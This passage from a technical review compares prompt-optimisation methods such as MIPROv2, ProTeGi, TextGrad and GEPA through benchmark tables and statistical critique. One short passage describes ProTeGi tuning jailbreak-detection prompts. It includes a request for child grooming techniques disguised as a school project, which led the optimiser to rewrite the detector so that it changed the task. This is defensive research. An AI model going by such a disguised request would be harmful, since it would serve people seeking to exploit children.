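| Writing data-analysis code | 50 | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Choosing which agent should act next | 21 | 85.7% | 90.5% |
| Finding contradictions in prompts | 13 | 53.8% | 64.0% |

The clearest gains were in spotting faulty code. With the detailed prompt, bootstrapped demonstrations added 18 points. With the one-line prompt, MIPROv2 doubled the score from a baseline of 37.3% by changing only the instruction. Half of the code samples were faulty, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The lower baseline suggests that the one-line prompt misled the model about something basic, perhaps which answer meant "faulty". Even after optimisation, the one-line prompt scored below the detailed prompt with demonstrations.

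The choice of metric also mattered a lot on this task. GPT-4o-mini started with perfect recall, catching every faulty sample, but it also flagged a lot of good code. Optimising for recall could not fix that, and accuracy reached only 70%. Optimising for exact matches with the right labels gave the 82%. Llama 3.1 70B had the opposite weakness, missing nearly 30% of the faulty samples, and optimising for recall worked better for it.

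On the other tasks the evidence is thin. The gain is one conversation out of 21 for choosing agents and about one script out of 50 for writing code. The gain in the first row of the table is three errors instead of seven, and an unoptimised program that took a majority vote of several answers scored 90%. Lemos and colleagues report that a hand-written prompt for this task had 100% recall, 72.4% precision (the share of its alarms that were right) and 59% accuracy. Those figures can't all be correct, since the first two imply an accuracy of at least 72%.

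The abstract reports a rise from 46.2% to 64.0% in finding contradictions. The 46.2% is the score of a different, longer prompt that the team wrote by hand. The prompt that MIPROv2 improved started at 53.8%, or 7 of 13 examples. Adding demonstrations gave 61.5%. Lemos and colleagues reached 76.9% by giving a modified MIPROv2 their own constraints, such as "if you find ANY contradiction or inconsistency, the score MUST be 0.0". They had already revised the instruction after reading which test examples it got wrong, so the later scores probably overstate how well the prompt would do on new ones. The human-written constraints may well have helped, which would fit the 2024 finding that optimisers are poor at inferring rules.

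An optimised prompt may also perform worse outside DSPy. For the code-writing task, Lemos and colleagues copied the instruction into an existing agent, where it scored 90%. When they reproduced DSPy's full prompt format there, the score was 83%, below that of the original prompt. With 50 test scripts, the lower score could be chance. But DSPy's developers told them that its prompts depend on how the library calls the model, so a team should score the prompt again in the system that will run it.

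Other teams have tried MIPROv2 and kept their own prompts. In *Specification-Based Code-Text-Code Reengineering for LLM-Mediated Software Evolution* (2026), none of MIPROv2's candidates beat a prompt that already specified the output structure and the names to preserve. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), the hand-written prompt for GPT-4o-mini clearly outperformed MIPROv2's on one task, and MIPROv2's gain on the other was negligible. Both results fit the idea that a careful prompt leaves little room for improvement.

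The strongest practical result comes from a hospital task and a newer model, GPT-5.2. For *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts*, Conway, Hada and colleagues (2026) had two nurses mark up 203 invented conversations between nurses changing shifts. They used DSPy, with GEPA as the optimiser, to improve the prompts, and kept a quarter of the transcripts for testing. GPT-5.2's F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.51 to 0.76 on marking which passages gave the patient's situation, background, assessment and recommendations. On a checklist of topics the nurses should have covered, it rose from 0.77 to 0.85.

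On the third task, marking any uncertain language, F1 rose only from 0.35 to 0.41. The nurses themselves hardly agreed on what to mark. Their agreement score was 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.70 for the first task and 0.75 for the checklist. With the task narrowed to statements that a fact was unknown, agreement was 0.40 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.76 before any optimisation.

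## Revising prompts from written feedback with TextGrad and GEPA

In TextGrad and GEPA, a model reflects on some of the current prompt's failures before it writes the next version. They build on a 2023 method called ProTeGi.

### ProTeGi: criticise, edit and select

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, developed ProTeGi at Microsoft and tested it on prompts that sort texts into categories. On the support tickets, one round would go like this:

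1. Run the current prompt on a batch of training tickets and collect the ones it gets wrong.
2. Show a model the prompt and four of those tickets, and ask for four reasons why the prompt could have failed. One might be "The prompt doesn't say that a ticket can have several labels."
3. Have the model rewrite the prompt to fix each fault, then paraphrase each new version twice.
4. Test a sample of the new prompts and carry the best four into the next round.

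A round can produce 32 prompts to test, and running them all on every example would be expensive. ProTeGi therefore spreads its tests unevenly. At each step it tests the prompts with the highest value of

$$Q(p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(p)}}$$

where Q(p) is the prompt's average score so far, N(p) is the number of examples it has had, t is the number of steps taken and c sets the weight on uncertainty. Suppose c is 2, as in the experiments, and t is 10. A prompt with 80% on 40 tickets gets 1.28, and one with 70% on 10 tickets gets 1.66, so the less tested prompt goes next. With a budget of 25 examples per prompt, this rule reached an F1 of 0.83 on detecting attempts to get round a model's safety rules, against 0.77 for an even split.

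Pryzant and colleagues ran ProTeGi with GPT-3.5 on four yes-or-no tasks: detecting jailbreak attempts, hate speech, lies and Arabic sarcasm. They report an average improvement of 15.3% over the starting prompt and 3.9% over an APE-style search that rewrites prompts without criticism, but don't specify whether these are relative gains or percentage points. They also chose the best of the four final prompts by test score, which inflates the results. In a repeat with 12 runs per method, ProTeGi's accuracy on the jailbreak task was 81%, against 76% for the search without criticism. On the other three tasks, its advantage was one or two points. Test scores peaked after about three of the six rounds, which suggests that later edits overfit the training examples.

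Criticism can also lead to a rewrite that changes the task. In one case, the starting prompt missed a request for common child grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project. The model criticised the prompt for focusing too narrowly on attacks, and the rewritten prompt instead asked whether a message was about child grooming. ProTeGi depends on its scoring step to discard such edits.

### How TextGrad passes comments back through a pipeline

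ProTeGi improves one prompt at a time. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024; a version was published in *Nature* in 2025) extended the idea to systems of several model calls. Its method is modelled on the structure of backpropagation, the calculation used to train neural networks. Backpropagation starts from the error in the final output and works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed.

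TextGrad treats a pipeline as a graph. Each text (a prompt, a ticket, a list of labels, a reply) is a node, and each model call connects the texts it reads to the text it writes. Suppose the company's labelling prompt is "Label this support ticket" and its reply prompt is "Answer the customer". One update on the double-charge ticket could go as follows (the wording is invented):

1. The labelling module returns "billing".
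2. The reply module drafts a message that promises a refund and leaves out the sign-in problem.
3. A model judge comments on the draft: "This deals with the charge but ignores that the customer can't sign in."
4. TextGrad asks a model how the reply should change: "Add the steps for getting back into the account."
5. It asks how each input to the reply call should change to produce that better reply. For the reply prompt: "Tell the model to answer every problem in the ticket." For the labels: "Include login."
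6. It goes back one more call and asks how the labelling prompt should change to produce both labels: "Say that a ticket can have more than one label."
7. A model rewrites each prompt using the comments on it. The labelling prompt becomes "Label this support ticket. If the customer describes several problems, return a label for each."

Nobody graded the labels in this example. The comment about the second label came from a complaint about the reply, which is how TextGrad can improve a module whose own output has no reference answer. This works only if the comments identify the right module as the source of the error, a problem covered in a later section.

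In the notation of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the comments on any text v in the graph are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} = \bigcup_{w\,\in\,\text{successors of }v} \nabla\!\left(v,\,w,\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\right)$$

Here 𝓛 is the final evaluation, the successors of v are the texts produced by calls that took v as input, and ∇ is a request for a model to say how v should change, given v, w and the comments on w. The union sign means that TextGrad collects the comments from everywhere the pipeline used v.

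The update above takes nine model calls: two to run the pipeline, one to judge the reply, four to write comments and two to rewrite the prompts. For a batch of three tickets, TextGrad combines the comments on all three before rewriting the prompts, so the update takes 23 calls.

### Where the likeness to a gradient ends

A mathematical gradient gives a number for each weight, so it has both a size and a direction. If the error changes smoothly, a small enough step against the gradient will reduce it. A written comment such as "Say that a ticket can have more than one label" has no size. The model that applies it may add a clause or rewrite the whole prompt, and even the smallest edit may not help. Opposite gradients cancel when added, but TextGrad joins comments one after another, so the model rewriting the prompt would receive both "return more labels" and "return fewer labels".

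Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the gradient a metaphor. In their prompt experiments, they tested each rewrite on a validation set and adopted it only if the score rose. This check protects the user from a worse prompt, but it is only as reliable as the validation score.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested how closely textual gradients resemble the gradients used to train neural networks. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet improve its own prompts on graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with made-up operations. In some runs they gave wrong reference answers to the model that wrote the feedback. A neural network trained on wrong answers learns to give them, but the test scores in these runs did not fall significantly on any task. A hundred updates on the same 30 examples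 also produced no sign of overfitting.

Their explanation is that the rewritten prompts mostly contain general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short enough to finish, and rarely anything learned from a particular question. If so, correct labels matter little on these tasks. They would probably matter more to the support company, whose rule about adding "login" exists only in the labels. The experiment could also have missed a modest drop, because 30 runs per setting gave it a 79% chance of detecting even a large one.

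One of the best prompts for the liar puzzles included a false rule that the puzzles always have definite answers. The right answer is occasionally "unknown". The rule came from a model judge's feedback, which wrongly described a puzzle with no full solution as having one. The next comment generalised this mistake to all the puzzles, and the new prompt included it as a rule. The rule raised the score because the model had been answering "unknown" too often, and most of those answers were wrong.

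Melcer and colleagues also compared the chain of comments with a single request asking a model to read the results and write a better prompt. The chain did better on the liar puzzles but showed no significant advantage on the other two tasks. However, each system they tested had only one prompt, and passing comments backwards should matter most in a pipeline of several model calls.

### TextGrad's results in 2024

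For their prompt experiments, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to answer questions and the stronger GPT-4o to write comments and revise the prompt. TextGrad updated the prompt 12 times, using three training examples each time. The researchers compared the optimised prompt with a step-by-step prompt and with DSPy's random search over demonstrations.

| Task (GPT-3.5) | Step-by-step prompt | DSPy, up to 8 demonstrations | TextGrad, instruction only |
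|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 77.8% | 84.9% | 91.9% |
| Sorting words | 76.7% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 72.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

The counting and sorting tasks had only about 100 test questions each. TextGrad beat DSPy on counting by seven questions, about one and a half standard errors, and its gain on sorting was three questions, which could easily be luck. On GSM8K, the two methods scored the same with very different prompts, and adding DSPy's demonstrations to TextGrad's prompt raised the score only to 82.1%.

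The paper also tests revising single answers instead of prompts. On a set of hard programming problems, GPT-4o solved 23% on the first attempt, 31% with an earlier method called Reflexion, and 36% when TextGrad used test results to revise each program. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o went from 51% to 55% after three revisions and a majority vote over all the versions, so some of that gain may come from the vote. Each revision applies to only one answer, so the company would have to pay for new revisions on every ticket.

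### One round of GEPA

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) differs from TextGrad in that it keeps a pool of earlier prompts and revises one module at a time. Agrawal and colleagues presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. GEPA starts by scoring the original pipeline on every validation example. Each round then has six steps:

1. Sample a parent from the pool, where each entry is a full set of prompts for the pipeline.
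2. Choose a module to revise, taking the modules in turn.
3. Run the parent on a small random batch of training examples (the minibatch), recording each module's inputs, outputs and reasoning along with the metric's score and written feedback.
4. Give a model the module's current prompt and these records, and ask it to work out what went wrong and write a new prompt.
5. Run the revised pipeline on the same minibatch. If its average score is no higher than the parent's, discard it.
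6. Otherwise, add it to the pool and score it on the whole validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the entry with the best average validation score.

A minibatch of the company's tickets might contain the double-charge ticket, the one about the app crashing at login, and a feature request. The parent prompt labels only the feature request correctly. The metric's feedback includes the rule that staff add "login" whenever a customer can't sign in, so the model can write that rule into the labelling prompt. The new prompt labels all three correctly, so GEPA runs it on the 30 validation tickets.

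That round uses 36 rollouts, whereas a rejected revision uses six. If a third of revisions pass and each request to write a prompt counts as one more rollout, the 620 rollouts used for 20 candidates in the earlier generate-and-select example would be enough for about 36 revisions. The check in step 5 is weak. If the original and revised prompts are each right on 70% of tickets and their results are independent, the revised prompt will beat the original on three tickets about a third of the time. Many revisions that are no better will therefore reach the validation set, where most of the selection happens.

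### Choosing which prompt to revise

If GEPA always revised the prompt with the best average, it could spend its whole budget polishing one approach. It therefore looks for prompts that do best on individual validation examples. Suppose the pool holds three prompts and the validation set four tickets:

| Prompt | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | Ticket 4 | Average | Tickets with the top score | Chance of selection |
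|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.4 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 |

GEPA first finds the top score on each ticket and the prompts that reached it. It then removes any prompt that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every ticket and better on at least one. A fourth prompt that got only ticket 1 right would drop out here, because A also gets that ticket right and one more besides. The remaining prompts form a Pareto front, the set in which no member beats another across the board. If prompt k has a top score on fₖ tickets, GEPA selects it with probability

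$$P(k) = \frac{f_k}{\sum_j f_j}$$

The counts here are 2, 2 and 1, so the selection probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A rule that always took the best average would choose A or B and never revise C, though C is the only prompt that gets ticket 4 right. If ticket 4 is a cancellation, C may contain a rule about cancellations that the others lack. C may also have been lucky on one ticket, and the selection rule treats both cases the same way.

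Agrawal and colleagues used Qwen3 8B on four tasks to test GEPA's rule for choosing which prompt to revise. GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always revising the best prompt raised it by 6.1 points, and keeping a beam of four prompts, as ProTeGi does, raised it by 5.1.

GEPA's optional Merge step combines modules from different branches of the pool. If one branch has a better labelling prompt and another a better reply prompt, the merged pipeline gets both. Merge raised GPT-4.1 mini's average over six tasks from 65.2% to 66.4% but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 54.9% to 52.4%. Most of the loss came from IFBench, where the merged prompts scored 28.2%, below the original prompt's 36.9%.

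### GEPA's results on six tasks

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, which changes the model's weights, and with MIPROv2. Besides HotpotQA, IFBench, HoVer and the AIME competition problems, they used LiveBench-Math and PUPA, a test of getting help from an outside model without passing on private details. The scores for Qwen3 8B, an open model from 2025, were:

| Task (Qwen3 8B) | Original prompts | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
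|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GRPO needs access to the weights, so the comparison for GPT-4.1 mini has TextGrad in its place:

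| Task (GPT-4.1 mini) | Original prompts | TextGrad | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.0 | 62.3 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| IFBench | 47.8 | 48.6 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| HoVer | 46.3 | 47.7 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 78.6 | 85.7 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 49.3 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 63.8 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 53.0 | 59.1 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

The GEPA paper reports that GEPA beats GRPO by an average of 6 percentage points on Qwen3 8B, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. The 35-fold figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA reached its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO used 24,000. But a user can't tell during a run that the best prompt has already been found, and GEPA's full IFBench run took 3,593 rollouts. Over complete runs, GEPA still used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. Most of GEPA's rollouts were for validation, and it found its best prompts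 after only 79 to 737 training rollouts.

GEPA's advantage over MIPROv2 is larger. On GPT-4.1 mini, MIPROv2 raised the average by 5.6 points and GEPA by 12.2, or 13.3 with Merge. MIPROv2 could use demonstrations while GEPA wrote only instructions, so the result reverses the 2024 finding that demonstrations usually help more. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to newer models' better understanding of detailed instructions. GEPA's prompts were also up to nine times shorter than MIPROv2's.

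GEPA's gains varied widely by benchmark, from 1.7 points on IFBench to 20 on HotpotQA for Qwen3 8B. On GPT-4.1 mini, the HotpotQA gain was 31 points, and excluding it lowers the average gain from 12.2 points to 8.4. The 10-point gain on AIME is equivalent to three of its 30 problems. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points, so much of their content was specific to the tasks rather than to Qwen3 8B. These results show that GEPA beat the original prompts and several other optimisers, but not that it needs its pool and its reflection to do so. The next section covers an audit in which plain generate-and-select matched GEPA.

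### A starting prompt that GEPA could not repair

Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to find instructions that lower the score. The resulting prompt surrounded the rule about answer format with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its answers with the placeholder from the rule instead of a number. This suggests that a small fault in how a prompt asks for the answer can lower accuracy by more than most good instructions raise it.

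*Reflection in the Dark* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, ACL 2026 student workshop) found such a fault in a starting prompt supplied with GEPA itself. The prompt, written for the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K, asks for the final answer first and then the step-by-step solution. Because a language model writes its output in order, it commits to an answer before doing any working, and the solution that follows can't change it.

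Liu and colleagues ran GEPA from this prompt on Qwen3-4B with its built-in reasoning switched off, and used Qwen3-8B to write the revisions. The test score fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. They also started GEPA from a version repaired by swapping the two fields, and from a one-sentence prompt that asks only for the answer. The table includes VISTA, their own optimiser.

| Starting prompt (GSM8K, Qwen3-4B) | No optimisation | GEPA | VISTA |
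|---|---|---|---|
| Answer before working | 23.81% | 13.50% | 87.57% |
| Working before answer | 85.59% | 86.53% | 87.34% |
| Answer only | 20.67% | 21.68% | 85.67% |

Swapping two lines by hand raised the score by about 62 points, and GEPA then added less than one. When GEPA started from the faulty prompt, its accepted edits kept the order of the fields and added advice about the maths, such as that a round trip is twice the one-way distance and that the model should verify its calculations. Some of the advice quoted sums from particular training problems. Liu and colleagues sorted the causes of failure that the revising model gave, and the order of the fields was never among them. The mistake was plausible because the records showed wrong answers beside faulty working, which looks like bad arithmetic.

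The fall to 13.50% is less certain than the failure to improve, because it comes from one run with 50 training and 50 validation questions. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the revisions instead, GEPA finished at 23.43%, about where it started. In the run that Liu and colleagues chart, GEPA's best prompt scored 38% on the validation questions. A prompt that is right 13.5% of the time would almost never score that high on 50 questions, so chance alone almost certainly doesn't explain the drop.

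VISTA separates diagnosis from rewriting. One model names three possible causes of the failures, drawing on a list of common faults 90% of the time, and another writes a revision for each cause. VISTA tests the revisions on the same minibatch and takes the best one forward, labelled with its cause. In one round out of five, it instead discards the inherited prompt and builds a new one from what the model produces without guidance.

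The list matters most, because one of its entries describes this fault, an output format that puts the answer before the reasoning. When Liu and colleagues removed the list and let the model suggest its own causes, the score dropped to 22.97%. The experiment therefore shows that a model can fix a fault somebody has already described to it, but gives little evidence about faults missing from the list. Still, the extra step is cheap, as a run on GSM8K cost $0.20 with VISTA and $0.12 with GEPA.

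The support company can get much of the benefit by reading its starting prompt before optimising it. If the output format asks for the labels before the reasons, the company should swap them. DSPy's `ChainOfThought` already puts the reasoning first. The company should make the swap even if its current model copes with the wrong order, because the fault can surface if it later changes models. When Liu and colleagues optimised the faulty prompt with GEPA for GPT-4.1 mini and then ran the result on Qwen3-4B, it scored 22.74%.

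### Which runs the model should read

The revising model works only from what the optimiser gives it, so the choice of examples could matter as much as the method. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing examples on five datasets, within a search similar to GEPA's. Qwen3.5-9B both did the tasks and wrote the revisions.

Showing only failures gave the largest average gain, 8.0 points, compared with 7.5 for a balanced mix of failures and successes and 1.4 for no examples. Most of the gain from failures came from one dataset, LiveBench-Math, where the score rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. On graduate-level science questions the same approach lowered the score by 3.1 points, and on HotpotQA it found nothing better than the original prompt. The best method for HotpotQA alternated between showing examples and showing none, and raised the score from 37.6%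 to 45.3%. Each combination had a single run and at most 150 test questions, so the ranking on any one dataset is uncertain.

On LiveBench-Math, prompts written from failures alone broke fewer of the previously right answers than prompts written from the balanced mix (7.5% against 25.0%) and fixed more of the wrong ones (63.8% against 51.7%). On the science questions, however, the failures-only prompt broke 19.6% of the right answers and fixed 26.4% of the wrong ones. Because about two thirds of the answers were right to begin with, it broke more answers than it fixed.

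*Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) proposes a more selective mix, pairing a group of similar failures with successes of the same kind. In the ticket example, the model might see sign-in problems that the prompt labelled correctly beside ones it got wrong, so that it has to find what separates them. Random successes, such as simple billing tickets, would be much less informative.

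### Real failures against scores alone

*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) compared optimisers that show the model real failures with optimisers that don't. It used GPT-4o-mini on 82 harder GSM8K-style problems, with 30 training examples, 50 test examples and five runs per method. OPRO, which shows the model earlier prompts with their scores, returned the starting prompt every time. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises its own work without seeing which problems failed, lowered training accuracy from 33.3% to 16.7% before going back to the starting prompt. Singh concludes that feedback from real failures is essential.

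| Method (GPT-4o-mini, 50 test problems) | Average score | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt, unchanged by OPRO and Self-Refine | 62.4% | 2.7 |
| Hand-written prompt for maths, no optimisation | 70.0% | 2.5 |
| GEPA, as re-implemented by Singh | 34.0% | 7.0 |
| MAGE, Singh's extension of GEPA | 46.4% | 7.3 |

The optimisers had real failures to learn from, but they used them badly on this task. The two methods that left the prompt unchanged had higher test scores than the two that revised it. Singh attributes this to overfitting, because with 30 training examples a few similar failures can push the prompt towards a strategy that suits few other cases. DSPy's developers also warn about small datasets, and the support company, with 40 training tickets, faces much the same risk.

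The size of GEPA's fall is doubtful, though. Singh reports that the starting prompt scored 62.4% on the test problems, but elsewhere gives its accuracy as about 33%, the same as its training score. If the lower figure is the right comparison, GEPA's 34.0% is almost no change. Singh also tested a custom version of GEPA, limited to three rounds. On a set of logic puzzles, it scored 79.2%, the same as OPRO's unchanged prompt.

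Feedback from failures worked much better when one clear mistake caused most of them. Singh used a very small model (1.5 billion parameters) as a phone assistant that should book a cab for any transport request. Before optimisation, it chose the right tool for 1 request in 20 and usually set an alarm instead. After two rounds, it chose correctly for 19 in 20, averaged over five runs. Singh doesn't report testing the prompt on separate requests, so the final score may be too high, but such a large improvement leaves little doubt that the prompt fixed the problem.

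Singh also found that results vary widely from run to run. In a version of MAGE that keeps a Pareto front, raising the number of candidate prompts per round from three to five lifted the average score from 39.3% to 55.6%, but the standard deviation rose from 4.7 points to 17.5. Singh argues that the parts of such an optimiser amplify each other's randomness, though the five-candidate result rests on only three runs, too few to measure the spread well. The standard deviation in Singh's GEPA runs was 7 points, and with that much variation, two runs of the same optimiser on the same data will typically differ by about 8 points. A team that compares one run of GEPA with one run of MIPROv2 may therefore be measuring mostly random variation. Singh recommends trying a strong hand-written prompt first, then running the optimiser at least five times and reporting the average and spread.

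## Checking the result against a simpler method

An optimiser returns its prompt with a validation score that is usually too high, because the optimiser chose the prompt for that score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the excess for GEPA. They ran it five times per setting on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and scored the returned prompts on 600 new examples. On Banking77, where the task is to sort bank customers' questions by topic, the gain was 18.8 points on 16 validation examples but only 1.2 on the new ones. On TREC, another sorting task, the gains were 38.8 and 19.2 points. With 256 validation examples, the gains on the validation and new examples were within 3 points of each other.

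The larger validation set made GEPA's score more honest but did not make its prompts better. Scoring each candidate cost 16 times as much, so the search produced far fewer of them. MIPROv2, which writes its instructions in advance, did benefit, gaining 11.4 real points on TREC with 256 examples and 5.8 with 16. Either way, the user needs a separate check:

1. Before the search, run the plain prompt on the test set and save every answer.
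2. Run the optimiser at least three times, and run a generate-and-select search on the same training and validation examples.
3. At the end, score all the resulting prompts on the test set in one batch. Report each method's average and spread, but use the validation scores to decide which prompt to deploy.
4. Compare the old and new answers input by input, counting those the new prompt fixed and those it broke.
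5. Add up the cost of the search, including abandoned attempts, and the cost of running the new prompt.

### Using the test set once

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an attempt to improve a model that judges clinical notes. It reports that the best prompts gained five to seven points on the 20 consultations used to accept them and nothing on 47 others. An earlier attempt with a looser acceptance rule had produced a prompt that raised false alarms on 21.9% of new data.

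A test score is not a valid measure of a prompt if the optimiser had access to the test examples. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) deliberately gave an optimiser this access, using questions about the American law of hearsay. It scored 95.3% on 64 test questions, compared with 73.4% without access. Choosing among finished prompts by test score is a milder form of the same mistake. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), the best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points on a test of spotting toxic comments, less than the 2.7 points that the best of 36 would gain by chance.

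A small test set can't reliably confirm small gains. Hu and Tang found that scoring the old and new prompts on 64 fresh examples removed the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The support company's 50 test tickets can therefore confirm a gain of 20 points but not one of 3.

### Repeating the search

*When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports three runs of GEPA on each of several tasks, with only the random seed changed. With GPT-4.1 mini, the standard deviation of the test score was 4.0 points on HotpotQA, 2.1 on HoVer and 0.8 on IFBench. If another method's scores vary as much, the difference between one GEPA run and one run of that method on HotpotQA has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points.

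Testing on many examples does not remove this uncertainty. Giummarra and colleagues compared GEPA's maths prompt for DeepSeek with the one-line prompt on the same 250 problems and found a statistically significant gain of 5.6 points (p = 0.0047). They point out that this shows the prompt is better, but not that another run of GEPA would find one as good. The smaller the average gain, the more runs are needed to confirm it. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), GEPA had 250 calls per run and raised Gemma-4-31B's average score across seven tasks from 65.6% to 67.1%, but its HotpotQA score alone had a standard deviation of 3.9 points over three runs.

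### Inputs that got worse

Suppose the company's plain prompt labels 26 of the 50 test tickets correctly and the optimised one labels 36 correctly. The new prompt may have corrected ten labels and introduced no errors, or corrected 13 and introduced three. Either result is probably a real improvement, but if the three new errors are all on cancellations, the company may prefer to add a rule about cancellations before deploying the prompt.

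Mitra and Mahmud counted the answers fixed and broken by prompts that GPT-5 wrote and that were run on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 mini. On the hearsay questions with GPT-4o-mini, the optimised prompt fixed eight of the 49 test answers and broke nine, although its validation score had risen from 68% to 80%. With GPT-4.1 mini on IFBench, it fixed 12 of 42 and broke two. A model's answers also vary a little when the prompt stays the same, so a team should run the old prompt twice to see how many differ. In one such check, one answer in 42 changed, whereas an optimised prompt for the same task and model changed ten.

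### A control without reflection or evolution

Comparing the optimised prompt with the plain prompt shows whether optimisation helped, but not whether the expensive parts of the optimiser were necessary. To test this, Chen used generate-and-select as a control. It has the same tasks and scoring as the optimiser under test but leaves out reflection, evolution, merging and learned updates, so any gain it makes comes from proposing prompts from random training examples and keeping the best.

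Chen ran the control on GEPA's six tasks, with GPT-4.1 mini both writing the prompts and doing the work:

| Task (GPT-4.1 mini) | Plain prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | Control | Rollouts, GEPA | Rollouts, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 59.0 | 6,871 | 1,020 |
| IFBench | 48.1 | 51.2 | 49.8 | 51.5 | 3,593 | 620 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 7,051 | 7,068 |
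| PUPA | 80.8 | 83.6 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 2,426 | 920 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 1,839 | 320 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 57.3 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 1,839 | 620 |
| Average | 50.20 | 56.85 | 61.14 | 61.14 | 3,936 | 1,761 |

The average cost per task, including the final test, was $11.34 for GEPA and $7.70 for the control. Their average scores tied partly by coincidence, because GEPA's leads on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math exactly cancelled the control's leads on IFBench, PUPA and HoVer. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA's average was slightly higher (62.5 against 62.1). Each of these five tasks had the same leader as before, which is some evidence that the differences are real. But given the spreads Zhao and colleagues measured, GEPA's 6-point lead on HotpotQA could easily come from luck in a single pair of runs.

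The tie also depends on HoVer, where the control used as many rollouts as GEPA. Chen first ran the control there with 620 rollouts and got 45.7, then replaced that result with the longer run. With the short run, the control would have averaged 59.6 with only 687 rollouts per task. A team might reasonably accept a loss of 1.5 points for a search less than a fifth as long. Chen also extended the search on HotpotQA to 6,120 rollouts, which raised GPT-4.1 mini's score to 63.7, still below GEPA's 65.0, and left Qwen3 8B's score about the same.

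Melcer and colleagues found something similar in a method that uses written feedback. Results improved significantly when they tested five rewrites at a time and kept the best (p = 0.0014), but not when they tested a single rewrite and rejected it if it was worse (p = 0.44). Most of the benefit of validation came from having more prompts to choose from.

### The same optimisers in two papers

Agrawal and colleagues write that GEPA beats MIPROv2 on every benchmark with both models, and their tables support this. In Chen's runs, however, MIPROv2 scored higher than GEPA on IFBench with GPT-4.1 mini.

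| Task (GPT-4.1 mini) | GEPA's score, Agrawal and colleagues | GEPA's score, Chen | GEPA's lead over MIPROv2, Agrawal and colleagues | GEPA's lead over MIPROv2, Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 69.0 | 65.0 | +11.0 | +10.0 |
| IFBench | 52.7 | 49.8 | +3.6 | −1.4 |
| HoVer | 51.7 | 49.7 | +3.3 | +2.3 |
| PUPA | 94.5 | 90.1 | +11.1 | +6.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 59.3 | 48.0 | +8.0 | +1.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 64.1 | 64.2 | +2.3 | +6.9 |

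GEPA trails MIPROv2 on IFBench by about four questions out of 294. That gap is too small to show that MIPROv2 is better there, but it does show that GEPA's lead is less uniform than the original paper suggests. In *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026), MIPROv2 averaged 22.6 and GEPA 21.3 over five tasks with a Llama model, while GEPA was ahead with a Qwen model. Zhao and colleagues' three GEPA runs averaged 58.2 on HotpotQA, 49.6 on IFBench and 46.2 on HoVer, below the scores in both papers.

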